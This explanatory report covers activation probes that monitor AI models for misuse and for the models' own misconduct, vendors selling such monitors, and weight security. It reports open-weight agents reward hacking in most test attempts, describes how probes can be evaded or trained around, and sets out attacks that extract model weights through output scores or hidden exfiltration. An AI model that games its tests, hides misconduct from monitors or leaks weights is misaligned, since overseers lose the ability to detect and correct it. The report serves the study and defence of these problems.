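In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in "shadow" mode, where it made decisions but didn't act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth as much compute as running a single large classifier on all traffic.

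The probe accounts for only part of that saving. Anthropic had already built a cascade from two ordinary text classifiers, which used newer models and more efficient software. Replacing its first stage with a probe cut the remaining cost by a factor of about eight. That reduction is worthwhile for a developer, but a vendor without access to activations could still offer a text-only cascade at a higher price.

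Some evidence suggests that activations add information as well as saving money. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) described earlier Anthropic probes that performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. By January 2026, a probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract weapons information. It missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges, though it also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

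Averaging the probe's raw score with the classifier's worked much better than using either alone. Averaging two text classifiers helped only modestly, because they tended to make the same mistakes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* similarly found that a probe improved when combined with a language model that performed worse than the probe. The probe has no information about a user's request beyond what is in the text, so the benefit probably comes from analyzing that text in a second way.

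### Misconduct by the model itself

Both January systems are designed to stop users from misusing a model. The harm from such misuse is usually visible somewhere in the conversation, even if someone has tried to disguise it, so a good enough reader could find it. Misconduct that a model never writes down is harder to catch by reading the conversation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

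Goodfire's reward-hacking probes address this kind of misconduct. Its researchers studied three of the strongest open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents. They found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test. To find a matching signal in the activations, they used simple artificial examples of code and subtracted one average from another:

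$$w = \bar h_{\text{hacking}} - \bar h_{\text{honest}}$$

The subtraction gives a direction that separates the two groups without further fitting. To check what this direction represents, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that had hidden information in its output for later use. Neither resembles the coding examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like cheating in general.

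Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the chain of thought, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. This is the most important result for the case for white-box monitoring, though the research covered only open-weight models.

In October 2026 Goodfire announced monitors that detect malicious hacking. They caught 93% of malicious sessions on Kimi K3 and cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with Goodfire's estimate of about $200,000 for a language model. The difference matters because agents produce so much traffic. Goodfire notes that one Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts. If each were a single exchange, checking them all would cost about $89,000 with the monitors and $96 million with a language model. Real transcripts are often much longer, so the actual costs would often be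 higher.

OpenAI tests its layered monitor, which also starts with probes, on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic for problems the monitor missed. GAVEL, a rule-based method from academic research, detects narrow elements in the activations, such as making a threat or handling a payment, and lets users write rules about which combinations should raise an alarm. A bank could then change a rule without collecting new labelled examples, provided that detectors for the right elements already exist.

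### Why most alarms can be false

A 93% detection rate says nothing about how many alarms are real. That also depends on how often the monitor flags harmless sessions and on how rare harmful ones are. Imagine a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that catches 93% of them raises 93 true alarms. Suppose it also flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, a rate assumed here for illustration. There are 999,900 harmless sessions, so it raises about 1,000 false alarms:

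$$\frac{93}{93 + 1{,}000} \approx 8.5\%$$

Even if the probe judged 99.9% of harmless sessions correctly, fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real. That accuracy may be a generous assumption, because Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. At that rate, there would be about 7,000 false alarms, and only 1.3% of all alarms would be real.

Suppose a language model reviews the 1,093 alarms and is as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash was on short prompts in Google's tests. It would miss 8.58% of the harmful sessions. The harmless sessions have already triggered a probe, so a reasonable guess for the model's error rate on them is 14.09%, which was Gemini's error rate on security questions.

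| | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 93 | about 1,000 | 8.5% |
| Probe, then language model | about 85 | about 141 | about 38% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also removes eight correct alarms. At Goodfire's prices, and counting each session as one exchange, the probe would cost $185 and the reviews about $220. Sending every session to the language model would cost $200,000.

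The developer can recover some of the lost detections by lowering the probe's threshold, because a false alarm at this stage leads only to a review. Suppose the probe now flags 5.5% of sessions, as Anthropic's did, including 99 of the 100 harmful ones. The language model then reviews 55,000 sessions for about $11,000 and confirms about 90 harmful ones. If most of the others are ordinary prompts, on which Flash had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it wrongly flags about 165. If they are all difficult security questions, it wrongly flags about 7,700. So the benefit of a cascade depends on what kind of harmless sessions the probe flags, which is hard to learn without access to real traffic.

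Anthropic's system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, so its false-alarm rate can't have been higher than that. If real traffic were as rarely harmful as in this example, at least four in five of those refusals would still have affected harmless users. The figure also doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed, because nobody has labelled all the traffic it let through.

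The same arithmetic favours Goodfire's reward-hacking probes. If 500,000 of a million training attempts involve cheating, a monitor with the same assumed error rates would raise 465,000 true alarms and only 500 false ones. A probe's success at catching frequent cheating in training is therefore weak evidence that it would be useful against rare sabotage by a deployed model.

### What the labels leave out

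A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, which may differ from what its users want to detect. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include copying a solution from memory, recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can think about hidden tests and still solve the problem honestly. The high rates that Goodfire found therefore depend partly on what it counted as reward hacking, and a customer who wanted to catch only deliberate cheating might need different labels.

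The labels are also often secondhand. Anthropic took most of its probe's labels from a larger classifier that had read the text, so the probe learned to reproduce that classifier's judgement with less computation. This works for dangerous chemistry, where the text shows the harm. Labels are much harder to get for misconduct that a model never puts into words, because somebody has to know about an example before they can label it.

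Researchers can create training examples for probes by staging misconduct or asking a language model to write them. Probes fitted on artificial data sometimes work on real data, as Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* found for one type of probe that detects personal information. Researchers can also make better use of the few real examples they have. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes for spam and dishonesty with between one and ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples helped, even though they then far outnumbered the positive ones. Using a language model to produce variations on the positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many variations made the probe worse. Spam is much easier to define than a secret plan, so these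 results may not apply to probes for secret plans.

If researchers could tell what each part of a network does, they might need fewer labelled examples to build monitors. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a blog post, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that they mostly can. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open-weight language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. The standard view is that a single neuron, the smallest unit in a network, mixes several unrelated concepts. Other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism, and The Information covered the work under the headline *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the idea in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* by picking out individual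 neurons to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Networks may well be easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed, but that doesn't yet make labelled data unnecessary for a good monitor.

A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. If most of the cheating examples involve test files, it may learn to detect test files. Researchers commonly check a probe by confirming that it separates the two groups of examples, then steering the model along the probe's direction to see whether behaviour changes. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post, argues that this isn't enough, because a strong push along a merely related direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. In the post's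 own trials, the model did not depend on the direction in 5 of 22 cases, and an additional check flagged all 5. A monitor can still be useful if it detects something that merely accompanies misconduct, but it will fail without warning when one occurs without the other.

### When the model changes

Developers could also use a probe to prevent misconduct, by penalising the model during training whenever the probe fires. The model might then stop cheating, or it might keep cheating with slightly different activations that the probe doesn't detect. Both outcomes lower the penalty, so the developer can't use that probe to determine which has happened. Goodfire suggests uses that avoid this problem, such as pausing a training run or repairing the faulty tasks that reward cheating. A developer can also keep a second probe out of training and use it only as a check, though it may fail too if it relies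 on the same signal.

People who adapt their requests to evade detection can still sometimes get past any of these monitors, although Anthropic's testers found only one serious weakness in its full system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

Even without an adversary, a probe goes out of date when the developer releases a new model. The coefficients in $w$ correspond to positions in one model's activation vectors, and training another model can give those positions different meanings. If the new vectors have a different length, $w$ can't be multiplied with them at all. Anthropic ran its main probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but for the system that guards Sonnet 4.5, it used activations from Sonnet 4.5.

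Anyone with access can easily refit a misuse probe by running the old labelled requests through the new model, recording the activations and repeating the calculation. A probe for the model's own misconduct takes more work, because the new model may cheat in new ways and someone has to find and label examples. For both kinds of probe, they also have to choose a new threshold and measure the false alarms again, preferably on real traffic. An outside vendor needs the developer's cooperation for all of this at every release, and needs it before launch if the monitor is to work from the first day.

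## The market for products that read model internals

Most companies that sell AI security avoid this dependence on the developer, because their products never touch a model's activations. They read prompts, answers and tool calls, which the customer already has. A product that reads internals can cover only models whose weights its operator holds or has permission to use. This divides the market into four kinds of product:

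| Product | Who holds the weights | Who sees the alarms | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-and-action monitor, for any model | Makes no difference | The business customer | The business customer |
| Activation monitor for an open-weight model | The customer or its host | The customer, plus the host or vendor if either runs the monitor | The customer |
| Developer's monitor for its own closed-weight model | The developer | The developer | The developer, which can recover the cost through its prices |
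| Outside vendor's monitor for a closed-weight model | The developer | The developer, and the vendor if the contract allows it | Usually the developer |

### Products that read text and actions

HiddenLayer, a security company in Austin, Texas, sells several products that need different kinds of access. It raised $100 million in September 2026, which brought its total funding to more than $155 million, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. The company's contract terms, set out in HiddenLayer's *Product Specific Terms* (2026), describe four products:

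| Product | What it examines | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Discovery | Cloud accounts, code repositories and devices, to find which AI systems a company uses | None |
| Supply Chain Security | Model files, including weights | A copy of the weights |
| Attack Simulation | Text replies to simulated attacks | Black-box |
| Runtime Security | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and their results | Black-box, plus the agent's records |

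Only Runtime Security monitors a model in use. The "intermediate execution steps" mentioned in the terms are most likely the steps of an agent's work rather than activations, because the phrase appears in a list with tool calls and chains of actions. The customer sets the rules and receives the alerts, and the product can also remove sensitive data or block an action.

Supply Chain Security reads weights to search a model file for malware, backdoors and signs of tampering before anyone uses the model. A bank can't use it on a closed model, because the bank doesn't have the file. Even with an open-weight model, a clean scan doesn't show what the model will compute for a particular prompt.

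HiddenLayer's marketing is less precise than its contract. *The Most Comprehensive AI Security Platform* promises deployment "without exposing intellectual property, weights, prompts, or customer data". HiddenLayer's contract terms state that Runtime Security inspects prompts and outputs that may contain sensitive information. Both statements could be true if the software keeps everything on the customer's own machines, but a buyer would need to confirm that.

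In its funding announcement, HiddenLayer (2026) also reports that its annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold, but gives no starting figure. The company says it helps "a leading frontier model provider" protect more than 700 million weekly users. The announcement does not name the provider or describe what access HiddenLayer has, so it is not evidence that HiddenLayer reads a closed model's activations.

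Investors have backed several other companies that appear to work from outside the model. White Circle raised $11 million in May 2026 from backers who included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *White Circle raises $11M* (2026). Its software sits between a business's application and the AI provider and checks live inputs and outputs, according to Startup Mag. Zenity, which secures AI agents, raised $125 million in August, according to *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026), an announcement by Intel Capital, one of its investors. In November, Wheatley's *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer* (2026) reported on a startup whose product supervises agents in real time. Although the product is called an oversight layer, it oversees a customer's agents, not the company that developed the model.

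Text-and-action monitors can't detect a plan that leaves no trace in what the model reads, writes or does. But customers can use them with almost any model, and can switch models without waiting for someone to refit a probe.

### Products for open-weight models

A vendor that wants to read activations can begin with open-weight models, because it doesn't need the developer's permission. It downloads the weights, changes the inference server (the program that runs the model and returns its answers) to save activations, and fits a probe. Goodfire did the first two steps with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Its engineers modified an existing inference server, then collected 3 billion activations in one night. They could also steer the model partway through its chain of thought. Goodfire published this work in February 2026, about nine months before OpenAI named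 the company as an outside assessor.

Goodfire's website says its product, Silico, comes in versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. The company raised $50 million in its Series A, an early funding round, and later closed a Series B. Its Series B announcement listed the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Microsoft among its partners, so safety monitoring is only part of its business. The results for its monitors of reward hacking and malicious hacking come from Goodfire, which has an interest in selling the monitors.

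Resect AI launched in September 2026 with $25 million and a plan to prevent hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. As GeekWire reports, the company says its technology reads and changes a model's internal processing before a false statement appears, and keeps a record for auditors. Changing a model's processing in the middle of an answer requires white-box access. GeekWire doesn't name the supported models, but they must be open-weight unless a closed-weight developer has given Resect access. According to SiliconANGLE, the company is also building an open-source version, which would let customers inspect the monitor's code.

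Realm Labs makes a similar claim for its product Prism, which it says inspects attention patterns and token probabilities inside a model. The most detailed account, the profile *Realm Labs* (2026), is weak evidence because an AI tool compiled it without direct human checking. According to the profile, Realm raised $5 million, lists Anthropic as a customer and has Anthropic's deputy security chief as an adviser. The profile found no independent test of Prism and concluded that its internal inspection probably works only on open-weight models. Realm also sells a firewall that doesn't need access to model internals, so Anthropic could be a customer without letting Realm read Claude's activations.

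### What an inference host can offer

Many businesses pay a host to run open-weight models for them. To read the models' activations, these businesses need the host's cooperation but not the developer's consent. Fireworks AI, a host, has shown that it can read the internals of two models it offers, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-9B. It used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool from Anthropic researchers that lists the words most strongly associated with a model's internal state at a given point.

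In one test, Fireworks asked Kimi K3 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on either a sum or citrus fruit. The model wrote the same sentence both times, so an observer would have needed the prompts or the lens readings to tell the runs apart. The lens showed arithmetic terms at 9 of 10 positions in the first run and citrus terms at 8 of 10 in the second, and neither set appeared in the other run. Because the prompts stated what the model should concentrate on, this was a test of the lens, not the discovery of a hidden plan. Fireworks also notes that the result doesn't establish what caused the internal states.

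Another limitation of the lens is that it detects only single tokens, so it could not detect the numbers 21 and 42 in Qwen, which splits each number into two tokens.

Fitting the lens to Kimi K3 took about 592 GPU-hours, or 74 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, even though it used only 14 short passages. The method requires gradients, and each passage needed 7,168 backward calculations. A host or vendor does the fitting once per model and can spread the expense across every customer who uses the same weights.

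Fireworks has a commercial interest in these results, and its article ends by recommending both models to customers. The article describes research, not a service that sends customers their activations. A business that wants such a service may have to negotiate with a host or run the model itself. The business is still in a stronger position than a closed-model customer, because it can take the same weights to another host.

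Open weights can also come with conditions. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3. The requirement doesn't affect a bank that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff, but it gives Moonshot some control over which large hosts can offer the model.

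### How far open models lag behind

The market for these products would be small if open-weight models were much worse than closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. The top four models were closed, and the next four were open. Mozilla also estimated that open models could handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models could. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but it based these comparisons on data from outside research groups.

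UK AISI found a similar gap in cyberattack skills. Recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (quoted in Import AI, 2026). On 70 tests of narrow skills, the open model GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. It was somewhat further behind on a simulated attack that required many steps, getting as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older.

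Because open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months, demand for activation monitors should increase. A bank can now use an open-weight model for work that recently required a closed one, and it can choose its own monitor. It also has more reason to buy a monitor, because the developer's monitoring service doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

Demand could still be limited. Companies that want the strongest model have to use a closed one, and each new closed release reopens the gap with open models. Price and control over data are also good reasons to choose an open model, so growth in open-model use doesn't show that customers want to read activations. Vendors also need developers to keep publishing weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 but decided against it.

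The narrowing gap also creates a risk that these products can't remove, because they protect only businesses that choose to install them. Someone planning a cyberattack can run the same open model without a monitor.

### Monitors for closed models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all built activation monitors for their own closed models. In its safety report on its 2026 GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes new activation classifiers for two of them, Sol and Terra. The classifiers focus on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor that analysed the report, the system pauses the answer when a classifier detects a suspicious pattern, and a separate check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.

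The developer chooses what such a monitor detects, sets its threshold and receives the alarms. Customers are also inconvenienced when the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. Users may therefore notice that something has intervened, but they can't tell from an interrupted answer which internal signal was responsible or how strong it was.

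Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is the clearest public example of a vendor gaining access to a closed developer's models, but it doesn't give OpenAI's customers an independent monitor to buy. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire, which would have given it ownership of Goodfire's monitors.

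Some vendors want developers to provide internal signals directly. Mitiga, which sells software that detects attacks on cloud and AI systems, asked AI labs to expose the "J-space", a set of internal signals. Ten weeks later, Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* reported that there was still no feed of these signals. Mitiga has a commercial reason to want a feed because it could use one in its own products.

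### What customers of closed models can check

Vendors argue that customers of closed models have to trust the developer's own monitoring. These vendors usually sell an alternative, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it is correct for monitoring that reads activations. Customers can check other parts of the system more easily.

Suppose a bank uses a closed model in an agent that places trades. Besides buying a monitor that checks the agent's text and actions, the bank can limit the size of trades and require a person to approve unusual ones. If the developer's terms allow it, the bank can also send the model test requests and count the refusals.

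The bank can learn little about the developer's monitor from a refusal, however. The model may have refused because of its training, or an activation classifier or a second model may have blocked the answer. The result may look much the same to the bank in each case, so it could miss the failure of one safeguard while another was still stopping its test requests.

Misconduct by the model itself is even harder to test for. The bank can write a prompt that asks for help with fraud, but it can't easily make the model covertly place an unauthorised trade. Without examples of such misconduct, the bank can't estimate how often the developer's monitor would miss it. The monitor may not be designed to detect it. OpenAI's activation classifiers focus on sensitive domains, and an unauthorised trade can look like any other trade.

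The bank also has no direct way to tell whether a monitor is switched on. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor, for instance, was not running during the break-in at Hugging Face. That lapse occurred in an internal test, not in a customer's product, but a similar one would be just as hard for a customer to detect.

Developers still have a good case that they are best placed to do the monitoring. They already compute the activations for every answer, so reading them takes little extra computation, and they can refit their monitors to a new model before customers get access to it.

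Developers also see more traffic than any one customer. OpenAI describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that wouldn't be clear from any single moment. Someone could split an attack into requests that each look harmless, and a bank that saw only one of those requests would have little reason to suspect an attack. But the bank knows whether its client authorised a trade, and the developer usually doesn't, so the developer's monitor and the bank's own controls catch different problems.

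This is a strong argument for letting developers operate activation monitors, but a weaker one for letting them do so without outside oversight. A developer can have access to a model's internals and not use it. Henry searched METR's 91-page report on the break-in and OpenAI's 51-page report, and found that neither contained the word "activation" or "interpretability". The reports give no indication that anyone read the main model's internals during the incident. Henry attributes this partly to immature tools, and quotes a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques work poorly on large models and long agentic tasks.

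A business customer could leave the monitoring to the developer and still ask for evidence about it. The developer could report when the monitor was running, what it was designed to detect and how many staged examples it caught, without giving the customer access to the weights. The customer would still need someone other than the developer to confirm that the report was accurate.

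## Weight security: what each kind of access can leak

Weight security means preventing people from copying or altering a model's weights without permission. Developers fear copying most, because a thief could run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a model of that kind at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could also use the model without the developer's monitors or restrictions, and the developer couldn't take the weights back. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

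### Who might steal a model

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. The list runs from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. The researchers then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One thing it requires |
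|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
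| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

A vendor's staff would have approved access to a developer's systems, so they would pose a risk similar to that of insiders. SL2 does not account for insiders, so SL3 is the lowest level designed for that risk. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

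Leading developers now use RAND's levels to describe their security targets. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires models with dangerous capabilities to have a recommended level of weight security. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* gives this level for misuse risks as "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But Google can accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better. If every developer used this reasoning, none would have to improve its security before the others did.

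Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, is partly meant to protect weights from theft. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's policy now requires protection against insiders and recommends RAND's SL4 to the whole industry.

Estimates of developers' actual security come from outside the companies. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, made a similar kind of estimate but warned that the true levels are not public. If SL3 is about right, a state intelligence agency that made a serious effort could probably steal a leading model today, whether or not a monitoring vendor had access to it.

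The companies are also planning for stronger attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafted with advice from security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out requirements that would let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are meant to counter an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Under the draft, anything that needs direct access to the weights, including interpretability work, has to run inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network within one building. Only tested and signed code may run there, and a physical limit on bandwidth caps how much data can leave. A vendor could still supply a monitor to such a developer, but the monitor would have to run inside the enclave and send out very little data.

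### Text and output scores

Each further kind of access reveals more about a model's weights, and ordinary text reveals the least. A competitor can train a new model to imitate a large collection of another model's answers (distillation), but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that the imitation usually performs much worse than the original. Every paying customer can already read the model's text, so a vendor that reads only text adds little to the risk of theft.

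Output probabilities reveal more, because the model computes them directly from its last weight matrix. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to extract exact information about the weights of commercial models for the first time. Before the softmax, the model's raw scores for the next token are

$$z = W_U\,h$$

Here $h$ is the final vector after normalization. It contains $d$ numbers, where $d$ is called the model's width. The list $z$ contains one score for each token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 scores, but they all depend on only the $d$ numbers in $h$.

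An attacker can therefore find $d$ by sending many different prompts, collecting the lists of scores, and counting how many are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This count stops growing at $d$. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped at 2,048.

The same data reveal the matrix $W_U$, except for one ambiguity. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$,

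$$W_U\,h = (W_U\,G)(G^{-1}h)$$

so $W_U$ and $W_U G$ can produce exactly the same scores. The attacker gets some version of the last layer, "up to a linear change", without knowing which one the model uses.

Commercial interfaces did not return the full list of scores, but OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a reference token, and repeated this across the vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the last layer of two small models, Ada for $4 and Babbage for $12. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the numbers and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 Turbo widths.

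OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, the paper proposes refusing any request that uses a bias and asks for log-probabilities, because having both makes the attack ten times cheaper. But an attacker can still run a slower version with bias alone, by adjusting it until the model's top token changes.

All of this exposes only a small fraction of a model's weights. In a model with a trillion weights, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer holds a billion weights, or a thousandth of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because the steps in between are not linear. Still, developers often keep a model's width secret because it gives outsiders a clue to the model's total size. Charnock and colleagues list this leak among the risks of giving evaluators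 grey-box access.

### Activations, gradients and fine-tuning

Activations would remove the ambiguity in Carlini's result. Someone who had $h$ as well as $z$ for $d$ independent tokens could solve $z = W_U h$ for the true matrix. Casper and colleagues warned about this leak, which exists wherever an outsider sees both the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix. A monitor usually needs only the vector between one layer and the next. Attention and other non-linear steps lie between two such vectors, so nobody can recover a whole layer by solving linear equations. A thief could instead train a substitute for each layer on its recorded inputs and outputs. This should be easier than imitating the whole model from its text, though how much easier is unclear.

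Gradients can expose weights even more directly. The score for token $i$ is $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is one row of the last matrix. The gradient of that score with respect to the final vector is

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h} = w_i$$

A single request for this gradient would return a full row of the model's weights, and 100,000 such requests would return the whole matrix with no ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that used gradients to copy small two-layer networks almost exactly, but they add that such methods don't carry over to production language models, which are far larger and built differently. The gradients that developers use in training include one value for every weight, so a full set takes up at least as much space as the model.

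The main danger of fine-tuning access is misuse. An outsider can fine-tune a model through an interface while both the original and the fine-tuned weights stay on the developer's machines. But fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who could fine-tune a model and also examine its safety classifiers would learn how to evade those classifiers. If that knowledge leaked, it would help attackers target the model that customers use, even without its weights.

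Anyone with a copy of the weights has every kind of access described above. They can compute any activation or gradient and fine-tune the model as much as they want, and the developer can no longer withdraw access.

### How much data leaves the building

The amount of data that a monitor exports matters as well as its content. Take a model with $10^{12}$ weights stored at one byte each, which makes 1 terabyte. If one activation vector has 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, it takes up 20 kilobytes for each token and layer. Then

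$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{20{,}000\ \text{bytes per token}} = 50\ \text{million tokens}$$

A developer that exported one layer's activations for 50 million tokens would send out as much data as the whole model contains. A probe's score takes up four bytes per token, 5,000 times less than the activations.

Thieves can also compress the weights first. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs efficiently, but a thief can accept damage and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues squeezed a small open model to about 1.15 bits per weight, a sixteenth of its original size by their count, and after repair it lost only 1.6% on a standard test of knowledge. They think larger models may compress further, perhaps to 0.1 bits per weight, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, without showing that a large model still worked.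 At 1.15 bits per weight, the 1-terabyte model would shrink to 144 gigabytes:

| What the developer exports | Size per token | Tokens to match the full model | Tokens to match the compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from 50 layers | 1 megabyte | 1 million | 144,000 |
| Activations from one layer | 20 kilobytes | 50 million | 7.2 million |
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 250 billion | 36 billion |

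Fifty million tokens of real activations are not a copy of the model, but an attacker who had taken over the server could send weights in their place, or hide weights among them, and the amount of traffic would look normal. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that limiting outbound data also limits theft, because if only 10 gigabytes leave a datacentre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. A developer that exports activations has to set this limit thousands of times higher than one that exports scores.

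Exporting scores is therefore much safer for the weights. A score takes up about as much space as the token's text, so sending scores roughly doubles the traffic that the developer has to send anyway. The developer can reduce the added traffic by rounding the scores or sending only alarms.

An interface that returns only scores must also limit how many probes a vendor can run if it is to protect the activations. The vendor knows a linear probe's coefficients, so each score gives it one equation about the activation vector. If the vector has 10,000 numbers, a vendor that ran 10,000 different probes on the same token could reconstruct it almost exactly.

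### Limiting and checking what goes out

Some of RAND's experts thought limits on outbound data were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to customers. Limiting outbound data is difficult because a model has to send answers to its users, and an attacker who controls the server can hide stolen data in those answers by choosing one plausible word over another.

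*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to check for model weights hidden in a server's responses. The random numbers that a model uses to pick each token are generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer fixes the seed, a second, trusted server can run the same prompt and work out which token the first server should have sent. Honest servers sometimes differ, because tiny rounding errors can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. A server that is hiding data should differ more often, or in places where rounding errors are less likely to be the cause.

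In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Compression works in the thief's favour here. Brown and colleagues model the number of days a theft takes, $T$, and its chance of success as

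$$T = \frac{M\,c}{E\,N\,s}, \qquad P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^T$$

where $M$ is the size of the model, $c$ is the fraction left after compression, $E$ is the data sent to each user per day, $N$ is the number of accounts the thief controls, $s$ is the share of the data that can carry a hidden message, and $p$ is the chance of discovery each day. Suppose $p$ is 1%. A theft that takes 200 days then succeeds about 13% of the time. If the thief first compresses the weights to 144 gigabytes, it takes 29 days and succeeds about 75% of the time. So the check buys much less time than its headline figure suggests, although 29 days is still far better than a few hours.

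Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make theft harder or less rewarding. They favour a hidden watermark in the weights, which is cheap and lets the developer prove where a stolen model came from. A watermark might deter a vendor with a reputation to lose, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service with no plans to publish the model.

A patient thief can try to stay within the normal rate of honest differences. To catch one, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence over many answers. For each answer $j$, they record whether it contains a mismatch that rounding errors would rarely explain ($A_j = 1$) or not ($A_j = 0$). They then multiply:

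$$M_J = \prod_{j=1}^{J}\big[1 + \lambda_j\,(A_j - q)\big]$$

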